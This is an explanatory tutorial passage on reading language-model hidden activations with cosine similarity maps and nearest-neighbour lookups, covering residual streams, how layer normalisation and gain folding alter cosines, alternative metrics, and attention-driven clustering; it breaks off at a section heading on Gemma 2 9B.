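# Similarity maps and nearest-neighbour lookups for reading the hidden activations of language models

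## Token vectors, hidden activations and cosine similarity

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It represents each piece as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and changes that vector layer by layer until it can be used to make a prediction. The intermediate vectors are the model's hidden activations. They must contain whatever the model has computed about the text, but people can't interpret hundreds or thousands of numbers just by looking at them.

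A similarity map is a heat map showing how similar the activations are at every pair of positions in a text. A nearest-neighbour lookup ranks a collection of labelled vectors by their similarity to a single activation, and researchers use it to learn which known vector the activation resembles. Neither tool needs any training, because both only multiply and add numbers that the finished model already produces. How far to trust the results depends on what the vectors are and on what "similar" means for them.

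### From text to prediction

The models are decoder-only transformers, the usual design for text generators, in which each position can use the text on its left but not on its right. Their input consists of tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, often with the preceding space attached. Words in other languages are split into more tokens: the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. Punctuation marks and stretches of whitespace can also be tokens.

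For its main example, the tutorial *LLM Basics* runs a short sentence about a cat through OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta. A program called a tokeniser cuts the sentence into seven tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | " The" | " cat" | " went" | " up" | " the" | " stairs" | "." |
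| Number | 20 | 4758 | 439 | 62 | 5 | 16745 | 4 |

The tokens " The" and " the" have different token numbers, so at the input they are as separate as any two words, and any similarity between them comes from training.

Each number then picks out one row of the embedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This row is the token embedding. OPT-125m's matrix has roughly 50,000 rows of 768 coordinates. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and 768 to 8,192 coordinates. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector for the token's position at this stage, while LLaMa brings position in later, inside the attention calculation (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*).

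From here on each of the seven positions has a running total of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer makes two additions to it. In a simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with x for the vector at one position:

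x_mid = x + Attn(x and the vectors to its left)

x_new = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Attn is the attention block, the only component that moves information between positions. It contains several heads that work in parallel. At position 5, " the", each head computes a "query" vector, takes its dot product with a "key" vector from each of positions 1 to 5, and turns the five scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the "value" vectors from those positions, weighted accordingly. The total at position 5 therefore receives information from " The", " cat", " went", " up" and itself.

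FFN, the feed-forward block, multiplies a position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at every position and takes only that position's vector as input. Before each block, layer normalisation rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size.

A hidden activation is the sum of many vectors, with no record of the individual vectors. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick counts some 494,000 vectors from the feed-forward blocks and 8 million from attention that go into the final vector in Llama 3 8B when the input is about 8,000 tokens, though many have weights close to zero.

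The unembedding matrix turns the final-layer vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Position 7 yields a prediction for the token after the full stop. Position 5, which holds " the", yields a prediction for the token after it, which in this text is " stairs". As a result, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in an earlier draft of their textbook, the residual stream represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the following one in the highest layers.

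### Token embedding, hidden activation, unembedding vector

The word "embedding" is ambiguous because writers use it for nearly every vector described so far. Elhage and colleagues avoid using it for the residual stream, arguing that the stream at one position often has space reserved for information about other tokens.

A token embedding is the same in every text, so " bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about money. A hidden activation is specific to one position, in one text, at one layer. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of someone who walks along a pond and notices a tree along the bank. After a few layers, attention can bring in information from " pond", and the activation at " bank" then differs from what it would be in a sentence about loans.

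The left-to-right rule limits this. The same textbook gives two versions of a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross the road, one because "it" was too tired and the other because "it" was too wide. Readers take "it" to mean the chicken in the first and the road in the second. In a decoder-only model, the activation at "it" is identical in both, because the sentences don't differ until about three tokens later. If the model represents the difference, it does so at the later positions, and a similarity map comparing the two "it"s would not show it.

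The term "hidden activation" also doesn't specify where in a layer a vector comes from. Ning and colleagues record six vectors per layer at every position: the output of each normalisation, the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream after each addition. Seven tokens in a twelve-layer model therefore produce 504 vectors. In the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa, they found that attention outputs and feed-forward outputs form clearly separate groups. If a comparison mixes the two, the similarities would probably reflect which component produced each vector more than anything about the text.

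The model also has an unembedding vector for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the last hidden vector. Models with weight tying use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 do this, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 use separate matrices.

When a model has separate input and output vectors for each token, the two have very little in common. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's two vectors in an untied version of the model OLMo-1B. Their average cosine similarity was 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Fitting the best linear map from one set of vectors to the other raised the average only to 0.574.

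Elhage and colleagues had already given a reason to expect something like this. If a token's embedding went straight to the unembedding matrix with no layers in between, the model could at best predict which token tends to come next. The embedding of "Barack" should therefore produce a high score for "Obama", but not necessarily for "Barack" itself.

Lopardo and colleagues also compared a tied OLMo-1B with its untied counterpart. Again after a linear fit, the tied model's shared vectors matched the untied model's unembedding vectors (0.719) better than its token embeddings (0.525). In an untied model, a nearest-neighbour lookup has to specify which of each token's two vectors it uses. In a tied model each token has only one vector, but that vector is more like an unembedding vector, which is used for prediction, than an input embedding.

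### Dot product, distance and cosine

Take two vectors with three coordinates each, a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (4, 4, 2).

- The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results: 1×4 + 2×4 + 2×2 = 16.
- The Euclidean distance is the straight line between the two endpoints: √((1−4)² + (2−4)² + (2−2)²) = √13, or about 3.61.
- The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, which gives 3 for a and 6 for b, so the cosine is 16/18, or about 0.89.

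Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Doubling b to (8, 8, 4) doubles the dot product to 32 and increases the distance to about 9.43, but the cosine stays at 0.89.

The choice between them can change the answer completely. Jurafsky and Martin describe words by how often they occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia, which gives (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". Here is how "digital" compares with the other two:

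| | Dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "information" | 12,254,481 | 2,833 | 0.996 |
| "cherry" | 19,014 | 2,404 | 0.018 |

Distance places "digital" closer to "cherry" than to "information" because "information" is a more frequent word and has larger counts. The dot product ranks the two correctly, but it favours long vectors. The dot product of "digital" with itself is 5,621,414, less than half its dot product with "information", so by this measure "digital" is more similar to "information" than to itself. Cosine similarity avoids both problems because it ignores vector length.

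The disagreement disappears if one divides every vector by its own length first. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2(u·v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

For vectors scaled to length 1, the distance always falls as the cosine rises, so both measures put a vector's neighbours in the same order. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine. With a and b from above, the scaled vectors are (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Their squared distance is 2/9, which equals 2 − 2×(8/9).

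Elhage and colleagues observe that, layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. To the extent that this holds, no single coordinate has a guaranteed meaning, but the rotation preserves lengths and angles. This is another reason to compare whole vectors by their angles.

A cosine still has to be compared with a baseline for the model. Guha computed the similarity of all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of open models and found that the models fall into two groups. In one group, unrelated tokens have cosines close to 0, and a threshold two standard deviations above the average is still below 0.1. A cosine of 0.3 is unusually high in these models, and the pairs with unusually high cosines include variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". In the other group, nearly all of which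 are models with tied matrices, the average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so a cosine of 0.3 may not show that two tokens are related.

### A direction with a length

A token vector is better pictured as an arrow, with a direction and a length, than as a point in space, because the model computes logits with dot products rather than straight-line distances. The dot product of an activation and a token vector is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. *LLM Basics* is mostly about why it is misleading to imagine the model moving each activation through space until it lands nearest to the right word.

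Doubling the length of the vector that enters the unembedding matrix, without changing its direction, doubles every logit. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but the model becomes more confident in its top choice. Treating the vector as a point shows only that it has moved, possibly far from every token.

Commenters under the tutorial disagree a little about why a vector's direction matters so much. One credits layer normalisation, which removes the vector's length before each block receives it. Another trained toy transformers without layer normalisation and saw roughly similar behaviour. That commenter attributes part of it to the training objective, but isn't very confident in the experiments.

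The first comment weakens the tutorial's account of confidence. Models commonly apply a final normalisation just before the unembedding matrix, which removes most of any extra length in the residual stream before they compute logits. This normalisation doesn't change the length of the unembedding vectors. In OPT-125m, most token vectors are about the same length, but some are exceptions, and tokens that the model never uses have very long vectors. For these exceptions, cosine similarity discards relevant information, because a long unembedding vector produces a more extreme logit than its direction alone would.

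### Resemblance and cause

For the sentence about the cat, a similarity map at one layer is a 7-by-7 grid. The diagonal is always 1 and the halves on either side of it mirror each other, which leaves 21 cosines to compute. Looking up the activation at position 5 among OPT-125m's token embeddings takes about 50,000 cosines. An ordinary laptop can do either calculation in moments.

If the activations at " The" and " the" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the two vectors point in much the same direction. It doesn't follow that one position influenced the other, or that any later layer uses the similarity. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, whereas a single attention head, as Elhage and colleagues note, works with a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Two activations can therefore have a high cosine similarity and still differ in the part that determines the next token. Testing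 whether the similarity affects the model's output requires changing the activation, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the output changes.

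## What layer normalisation does to a comparison

Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so researchers can compare two positions using either the originals or the copies, and the cosines may differ. How much they differ depends on the type of normalisation and on two sets of numbers the model learns in training.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

LayerNorm is the older type, and GPT-2 uses it. For a vector x with d coordinates, it starts from the mean and standard deviation of those coordinates:

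μ = (1/d) Σ x_i

σ = √((1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)²)

LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i (x_i − μ)/σ + β_i

The gain g and the bias β each contain one learned number per coordinate. Each normalisation step in the model has its own g and β, which are the same for every text and position. The model computes μ and σ separately for each vector.

RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, doesn't subtract the mean:

RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ x_i²)

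RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / RMS(x) + β_i

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced this method, includes the bias in its general formula, but Llama uses only the gain. In practice, both types of normalisation also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

### Four effects on cosine similarity

Dividing a vector by its RMS gives it a length of √d. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so RMSNorm without gain or bias leaves every cosine unchanged.

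The gain multiplies coordinate i of both vectors by g_i. For vectors u and v, the cosine becomes

Σ g_i² u_i v_i / (√(Σ g_i² u_i²) √(Σ g_i² v_i²)).

After the gains are applied, each coordinate counts towards the comparison in proportion to its squared gain. If one gain is five times as large as the others, its coordinate has 25 times the weight of any other.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction, or centring, changes the cosine to

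Σ (u_i − ū)(v_i − v̄) / (√(Σ (u_i − ū)²) √(Σ (v_i − v̄)²)),

where ū and v̄ are the means of each vector's own coordinates. This is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of coordinates. Geometrically, centring removes the part of a vector that points along (1, 1, ..., 1), the all-ones vector, as Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) show in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. It is a different operation from subtracting the average activation of a whole corpus.

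The bias adds the same vector to everything. If û and v̂ are the two vectors just before this step, their dot product changes from û·v̂ to

û·v̂ + β·û + β·v̂ + |β|².

The last term is positive and identical for every pair, so a large bias makes all positions look alike.

The vectors a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (4, 4, 2) from the previous section have a cosine of 0.89. With a gain of (1, 3, 1) and a bias of (2, 2, 2), the results are:

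| Operation | a becomes | b becomes | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, no gain | (0.58, 1.15, 1.15) | (1.15, 1.15, 0.58) | 0.89 |
| RMSNorm with gain | (0.58, 3.46, 1.15) | (1.15, 3.46, 0.58) | 0.98 |
| LayerNorm, no gain or bias | (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) | −0.50 |
| LayerNorm with bias, no gain | (0.59, 2.71, 2.71) | (2.71, 2.71, 0.59) | 0.70 |

Centring makes the cosine negative, because a is lowest in its first coordinate and b in its third. The gain increases the cosine, because a and b are both fairly large in the second coordinate. The bias then brings it back up to 0.70 without adding information about either vector.

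This example exaggerates the effect of centring. Both a and b are only about 16° from the all-ones vector, so centring removes most of each. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector. In six models the angle averaged between 88.7° and 90.0°, so centring removes almost nothing. In the seventh, GPT-2 XL, it averaged 101.5°. For two vectors at exactly that angle from the all-ones vector, centring lowers the cosine by at most 0.08.

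The gain matters more. Gupta and colleagues also measured the angle between each vector and its normalised copy. In Llama-3-8B it averaged about 20° for the normalisation before attention and 25° for the one before the feed-forward block. Dividing by the RMS can't turn a vector, and Llama's normalisation has no bias, so the gain must cause all of the turning. Across the seven models, the average before attention ranged from 11° in Pythia-6.9B to 49° in GPT-Neo 1.3B. A vector turned by 49° has a cosine of only 0.66 with its original. Such angles make large changes in the cosine between two positions possible, but they don't measure those changes directly.

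### The gains in GPT-2

The hidden activations of the smallest GPT-2 model have 768 coordinates, and each layer has two LayerNorms, each with its own gain for every coordinate. The position vectors that GPT-2 adds at the input vary almost entirely in a distinct group of coordinates, which the gains in the first layer scale down. In later layers the gains are less distinctive, apart from a few outliers.

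The most striking outlier is coordinate 138, which in many layers has a far larger gain before the feed-forward block than the other coordinates. In the token embeddings, common tokens tend to have higher values in this coordinate than rare ones, which may explain the large gain. Exceptions include fragments of curly quotation marks and the names of dragons from a mobile game. GPT-2 may start from a rough guess based on how common each token is, store that guess partly in coordinate 138, and adjust it to fit the context. This explanation is based only on the weights, and testing it would require tracing what the blocks do with the coordinate.

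If the explanation is right, cosines between the vectors that enter these feed-forward blocks partly reflect how common the tokens are. Two positions could look similar because both hold frequent words, even if the words have little else in common. The same positions could look less similar in the residual stream, where coordinate 138 has no extra weight.

### Normalising both sides

Researchers often compare normalised vectors because these are the only input a block receives. Normalisation also evens out the vectors' lengths, which vary widely in the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues found that residual stream vectors in Llama-3-8B had an average length of 12 and a maximum of 549. Once normalised for input to attention, they had an average length of 29 and a maximum of 46.

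A nearest-neighbour lookup also requires the activation and the reference vectors to go through the same normalisation. Suppose the residual stream at some position is the embedding of a token, a = (1, 2, 2), and RMSNorm has the gain (1, 3, 1). The normalised activation then points along (1, 6, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.88 with the token's raw embedding but 0.99 with that of another token, (0, 3, 1), so the lookup returns the wrong token. If the researcher normalises both embeddings too, the correct token scores 1 and the other 0.97.

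For each token, an attention head in GPT-2 produces a "pattern" vector, which the model compares with the normalised activations at other positions. McCormick therefore applies the layer's input LayerNorm to every token embedding in the vocabulary before searching for a pattern vector's nearest neighbours. In later layers this comparison is hypothetical, since GPT-2 never sends a bare token embedding into, say, its eighth layer. It shows which token the pattern would match best if the residual stream contained only that token's embedding.

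### Folding the gain into the next matrix

A block begins by multiplying the normalised vector by a weight matrix W. With x̂ for the vector after division by its RMS, and diag(g) for the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the block computes

W (diag(g) x̂) = (W diag(g)) x̂.

One can therefore multiply each column of W by its gain and set every gain to 1 without changing the model's output for any text. This step, called folding, does change the cosine between the normalised a and b, from 0.98 to 0.89 in the example above. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) leave the gain out of their formulas in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* for this reason.

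*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) does the same with the rest of LayerNorm, folding the centring, the gain and the bias into the attention weights of GPT-2's first layer. What remains is x/σ, which has the same cosines as the residual stream. *SliceGPT* (2024) also changes the residual stream, by moving the centring step back into the matrix that produces the previous block's output, so that each block adds a vector that is already centred. The residual-stream cosine between a and b would then be −0.50 instead of 0.89, again without changing the model's predictions.

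Interpretability researchers often use folding for convenience, so two people can study the same model, at what they both call the same place, and get different similarity maps.

### How arbitrary is the cosine?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, made a more general version of this objection. They studied matrix factorisation, a method used in recommender systems, which predicts whether a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying coordinate i of every user vector by some number and dividing coordinate i of every item vector by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. One training objective does not determine these scaling factors. In one special case, a permitted choice gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly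 0.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable choices of scaling produced very different maps of the similarities between items. A second training objective penalises large values in the user and item vectors separately. It has a unique solution, but the resulting cosines may not match people's idea of similarity. Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but they haven't shown this.

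*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested the idea on small image classifiers by multiplying the last hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting the classifier to compensate, so the predictions stayed the same. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on either, averaged 0.72. This means that between one and two of the ten neighbours were replaced on average, not 28% of them, as Cain describes it. In a network trained on colour photographs, the cosines changed by only 0.05, with about the same overlap between neighbour lists.

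Neither result carries over directly to the residual stream of a language model. In Cain's networks, the hidden vector goes straight into a linear classifier, whereas a transformer with RMSNorm first divides the vector by its RMS. Stretching some coordinates of the residual stream would change the RMS by a different factor for each vector, and no fixed matrix later in the model could undo that.

Rotations are still possible because they preserve length. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate the residual stream without affecting the output, after folding the gains into the adjacent weights. If the gains are left in place, the only permitted changes are reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). All these changes preserve cosines, so with RMSNorm, cosines in the residual stream are much less arbitrary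 than cosines measured after the gain.

An attention head gets its scores by multiplying vectors called queries and keys. If all of a head's keys are multiplied by an invertible matrix and all its queries by the transpose of the inverse, every score stays the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) therefore conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that cosines between keys are not properties of the function the model computes. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, restricts the choice of matrix but leaves enough freedom for the conclusion to hold. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding tokens based on the cosines between their keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs.

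A defender of cosine similarity can reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the cosines computed from them are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone drawing a broader conclusion should first check that the pattern recurs in other training runs. The reply seems adequate for a similarity map of one text in one model, provided the researcher reports where the vectors come from and whether the gain was folded.

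### Choosing a different metric

Another response is to replace the ordinary dot product with one that has a better justification. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) note that logits are dot products between the final activation and the unembedding vectors. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the transpose of A's inverse, leaves the logits unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities computed from the logits, so it gives no reason to prefer the usual dot product over the alternatives.

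They propose the causal inner product. For two differences between unembedding vectors, u and v, it is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. If A multiplies every unembedding vector, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ and the A's cancel, so the result doesn't depend on A. An equivalent procedure is whitening, which multiplies each vector by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and then takes ordinary dot products.

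The formula rests on the idea that causally separable concepts should be at right angles. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. English versus French and male versus female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The derivation assumes that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a random vocabulary word, and that there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space. These assumptions still leave one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 without a principle for doing so.

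In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs of the directions estimated for 27 concepts were close to right angles, and related concepts formed blocks. Later work gives reasons for doubt. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) used the metric to align representations of different languages in 17 models, but the metric's special directions had no measurable advantage over randomised ones. In Gemma 2B, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reached similar conclusions with and without whitening.

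This metric also doesn't apply directly to similarity maps, because Park and colleagues define it for unembedding vectors and leave the activations of intermediate layers to future work. Their framework implies a counterpart for final activations, λᵀ Cov(γ) λ′, which uses the covariance itself in place of its inverse. Scaled like a cosine, this is the Pearson correlation between the logits at the two positions across the vocabulary. Its meaning is clear, since two positions are similar if their logits are high for the same next tokens. It is harder to justify in a middle layer, where the activation still has many blocks to pass through. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines an inner product on hidden activations, but this also depends on an assumption about which directions should be at right angles.

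### Where to read the vector

The choice of vector often matters as much as the choice of metric, because a layer has several vectors to choose from and a high cosine similarity means something different for each.

| Vector | What a high cosine between two positions means |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, before normalisation | The totals of everything added so far point in similar directions |
| After the normalisation before attention | The attention block receives similar inputs from both positions |
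| After the normalisation before the feed-forward block | The feed-forward block receives similar inputs |
| Attention output | Attention adds similar information at both positions in this layer |
| Feed-forward output | The feed-forward block makes similar additions in this layer |
| Queries or keys of one head | Little about the model's function, since equivalent weights can give other cosines |
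| After the final normalisation | The model is likely to predict similar next tokens |

In the sentence about the cat, " The" and " the" may be similar in the early residual stream because their token embeddings are similar. Their attention outputs could still differ greatly, because only " the" has earlier words to attend to. A map of the attention outputs would show that difference alone, while a map of the residual stream would mix it with the similarity of the embeddings.

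## Similarity maps and the segments of a text

The similarity map of a text often has bright squares along its diagonal, and their edges can fall where the text changes topic. The model may have divided the text into topics, but several simpler mechanisms also produce squares.

### Making a map

1. Run the text through the model and store one vector per position, such as the attention output at layer 10. With n positions and d coordinates, this gives an n × d matrix X.
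2. Divide each row of X by its length to get X̂.
3. Multiply X̂ by its transpose: S = X̂X̂ᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity of positions i and j.
4. Plot S as a heat map.

For the sentence about the cat in OPT-125m, X is 7 × 768. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a map with a million cells and 499,500 pairs of different positions.

Step 2 gives every position the same weight, even where the vector is close to zero. Two attention outputs too small to change the residual stream noticeably can therefore produce a cell as bright as any other. Dividing all the vectors by the length of the longest instead would preserve their relative lengths, but then the longest vector tends to look similar to everything.

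The colour scale also affects how a map looks. If all the cosines lie between 0.80 and 0.95, a scale from −1 to 1 gives an almost uniform square, while a scale fitted to the data gives strong contrasts. Two maps can be compared by eye only if they use the same scale.

Maps of the residual stream should change gradually from one layer to the next. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that the cosine between successive residual stream vectors rose with depth in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,000 Wikipedia passages and looked only at the last token of each. Each attention block outputs a new vector, so maps of attention outputs can change more abruptly.

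### Reading a map

- The main diagonal carries no information, because it compares each position with itself.
- A bright square on the diagonal is a run of consecutive positions with similar activations. Its corners on the diagonal mark the first and last tokens of the run.
- A bright rectangle away from the diagonal links two separate passages, for example when an article returns to an earlier subject.
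- An isolated bright cell links two single positions, often two occurrences of the same token. If a whole phrase recurs, the cells form a short streak parallel to the diagonal.
- A stripe across the full width or height of the map is one position that is unusually similar or dissimilar to all the others, often because of a massive activation (an extreme value in a few coordinates).

A map can also combine several texts. One such map for OPT-125m covers four news articles, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code, with ten positions from each. Using ten positions reduces the risk that two texts look alike just because they have the same word in the same place. In the first layer, the attention outputs are similar for nearly all the texts. In the middle layers they have little in common, and towards the end, texts of the same kind form blocks. In the last layer all the outputs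 become more similar again, but the blocks are still visible. With only ten texts, it's hard to tell whether the blocks reflect the kind of text or its subject matter.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation is the sum of three vectors: one shared by all positions, one for the topic and one for the token. Suppose too that all these vectors are at right angles to each other, including those for different topics and different tokens, and that their squared lengths are 1 for the shared part, 2 for the topic and 1 for the token. Every activation then has a squared length of 4. The dot product of two activations is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts they have in common, and dividing it by 4 gives the cosine:

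- Two different tokens on the same topic: (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75
- Two different tokens on different topics: 1/4 = 0.25
- The same token in two topics: (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5

Here is the map for a text that goes from baking ("the cake rose") to traffic ("the truck stopped"):

| | the | cake | rose | the | truck | stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **cake** | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
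| **rose** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **the** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **truck** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **stopped** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The two topics form two blocks, and the repeated "the" gives a brighter cell outside them. The background is 0.25 rather than 0 because of the shared part. Removing the shared part reduces the squared length of each activation to 3 and changes the three cosines to 0.67, 0 and 0.33.

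A larger shared part makes the blocks harder to see. If its squared length were 10, two tokens on the same topic would score 12/13, or 0.92, and two tokens on different topics would score 10/13, or 0.77. The model would represent the topics as before, but the difference between the scores would shrink from 0.5 to 0.15.

In a real model nobody knows the shared part exactly, so researchers usually estimate it with an average activation and subtract that. The average should come from many other texts. Suppose it comes from the text itself, and the text is long, has few repeated tokens, and is split evenly between the two topics. The average then contains half of each topic vector. After the subtraction, the two topics' vectors point in opposite directions, and the cosines are about 0.5 within a topic and −0.5 between topics. The negative values come from the subtraction and don't mean that the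 topics are opposites. In a text with only one topic, the same subtraction would remove the topic vector, and the block would disappear.

### Why neighbouring positions become similar

The example assumes that every token carries a topic vector, even "the". The embedding of "the" is the same in every text, so the model has to add information about the topic at that position, which it can do through attention.

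Attention can create blocks even without any information about topics. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token so far in the current paragraph, and the value vectors it adds up all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. At the m-th token of the paragraph, the output is the average of m vectors. At a later token, the n-th, it is the average of n vectors, which include the same m. The dot product of the two outputs is 1/n, and their lengths are 1/√m and 1/√n, so

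cosine = (1/n) / (1/√m × 1/√n) = √(m/n).

The 100th token of a paragraph therefore has a cosine of 0.95 with the 90th token, 0.71 with the 50th and 0.32 with the 10th. Tokens in different paragraphs have a cosine of 0. The map shows a sharp-edged block for each paragraph even though the value vectors are all orthogonal to each other, so a block of this kind shows only which tokens the head averaged over.

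If the head averaged over the whole text instead, the same formula would apply with positions counted from the start of the text, and the map would have no edge at the paragraph break. An edge appears in a map of attention outputs only if the head attends to different positions or the vectors it averages change. In real text both probably happen together, because words about the same subject often have related vectors.

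### Clustering in an idealised transformer

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, study what this kind of averaging does over an unlimited number of layers. They treat each position as a point on a sphere, because normalisation fixes the length of its vector, and they treat depth as continuous time t. Point x_i moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j w_ij x_j), with w_ij = e^(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k e^(β x_i·x_k).

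The weights w_ij are attention weights, and a larger β concentrates them on the most similar points. P_i removes the component of the average along x_i, which keeps x_i on the sphere. In this simplified model, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, there are no feed-forward blocks, and every position can attend to every other.

Other mathematicians have shown that in three or more dimensions, all the points converge to a single point for any β of zero or more and almost any starting arrangement. Geshkovski and colleagues add that convergence is exponentially fast if the starting points are random and there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. In that case all the points start in the same half of the sphere. The point furthest from the centre of that half can't move further out, because attention pulls it towards an average of the others. The region containing the points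 therefore shrinks to a single point.

On a similarity map, every cell would eventually reach 1, leaving no segments, so blocks could appear only before then. In simulations, the points quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly, but Geshkovski and colleagues couldn't explain this intermediate stage theoretically. They also ran one Wikipedia paragraph through a trained model, ALBERT XLarge, and found that more and more pairs of positions had cosines near 1 as the text passed through its 24 layers.

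*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) adapts the model to decoders, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the value matrix is the identity, all tokens eventually converge to the first token's starting point, whatever the query and key matrices are. The first token stays there because it can attend only to itself. In a simulation with 200 points on a circle, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and had barely moved by time 500. Real models have a limited number of layers, so Karagodin and colleagues consider these long-lived clusters more relevant in practice than the final convergence to a single point.

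The value matrix can also prevent a collapse. Karagodin and colleagues expect points to repel each other if its largest eigenvalue is negative, and they found heads with such matrices in a trained ALBERT model. An earlier paper by Geshkovski's group, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), proved that the eigenvalues of the value matrix determine the kind of arrangement the points approach, and that the initial tokens determine where the clusters form.

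Experiments on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT with a handful of texts suggest that training counteracts the collapse. In GPT-2 Large with random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones, most pairs of positions have a cosine above 0.9 by layer 5. With the trained weights, cosines that high are much rarer and occur almost entirely within small clusters. Each trained model has roughly 50 clusters, which together contain about half of the positions. The number of clusters depends partly on the clustering method, which counts any two sufficiently close positions as a cluster. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, 12 times in the base version. If the trained base version applies it about 20 times, all the cosines rise to 1.

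The theorem therefore describes a tendency of attention that trained weights largely counteract. It also doesn't imply that clusters will be segments of text. In the version where every position attends to every other, reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way, so a cluster can contain words from anywhere in the text. A cluster forms a square on the map only if its members are next to each other, which depends on the text and on what the model has learned about word order.

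### Paragraphs in Gemma 2 9B

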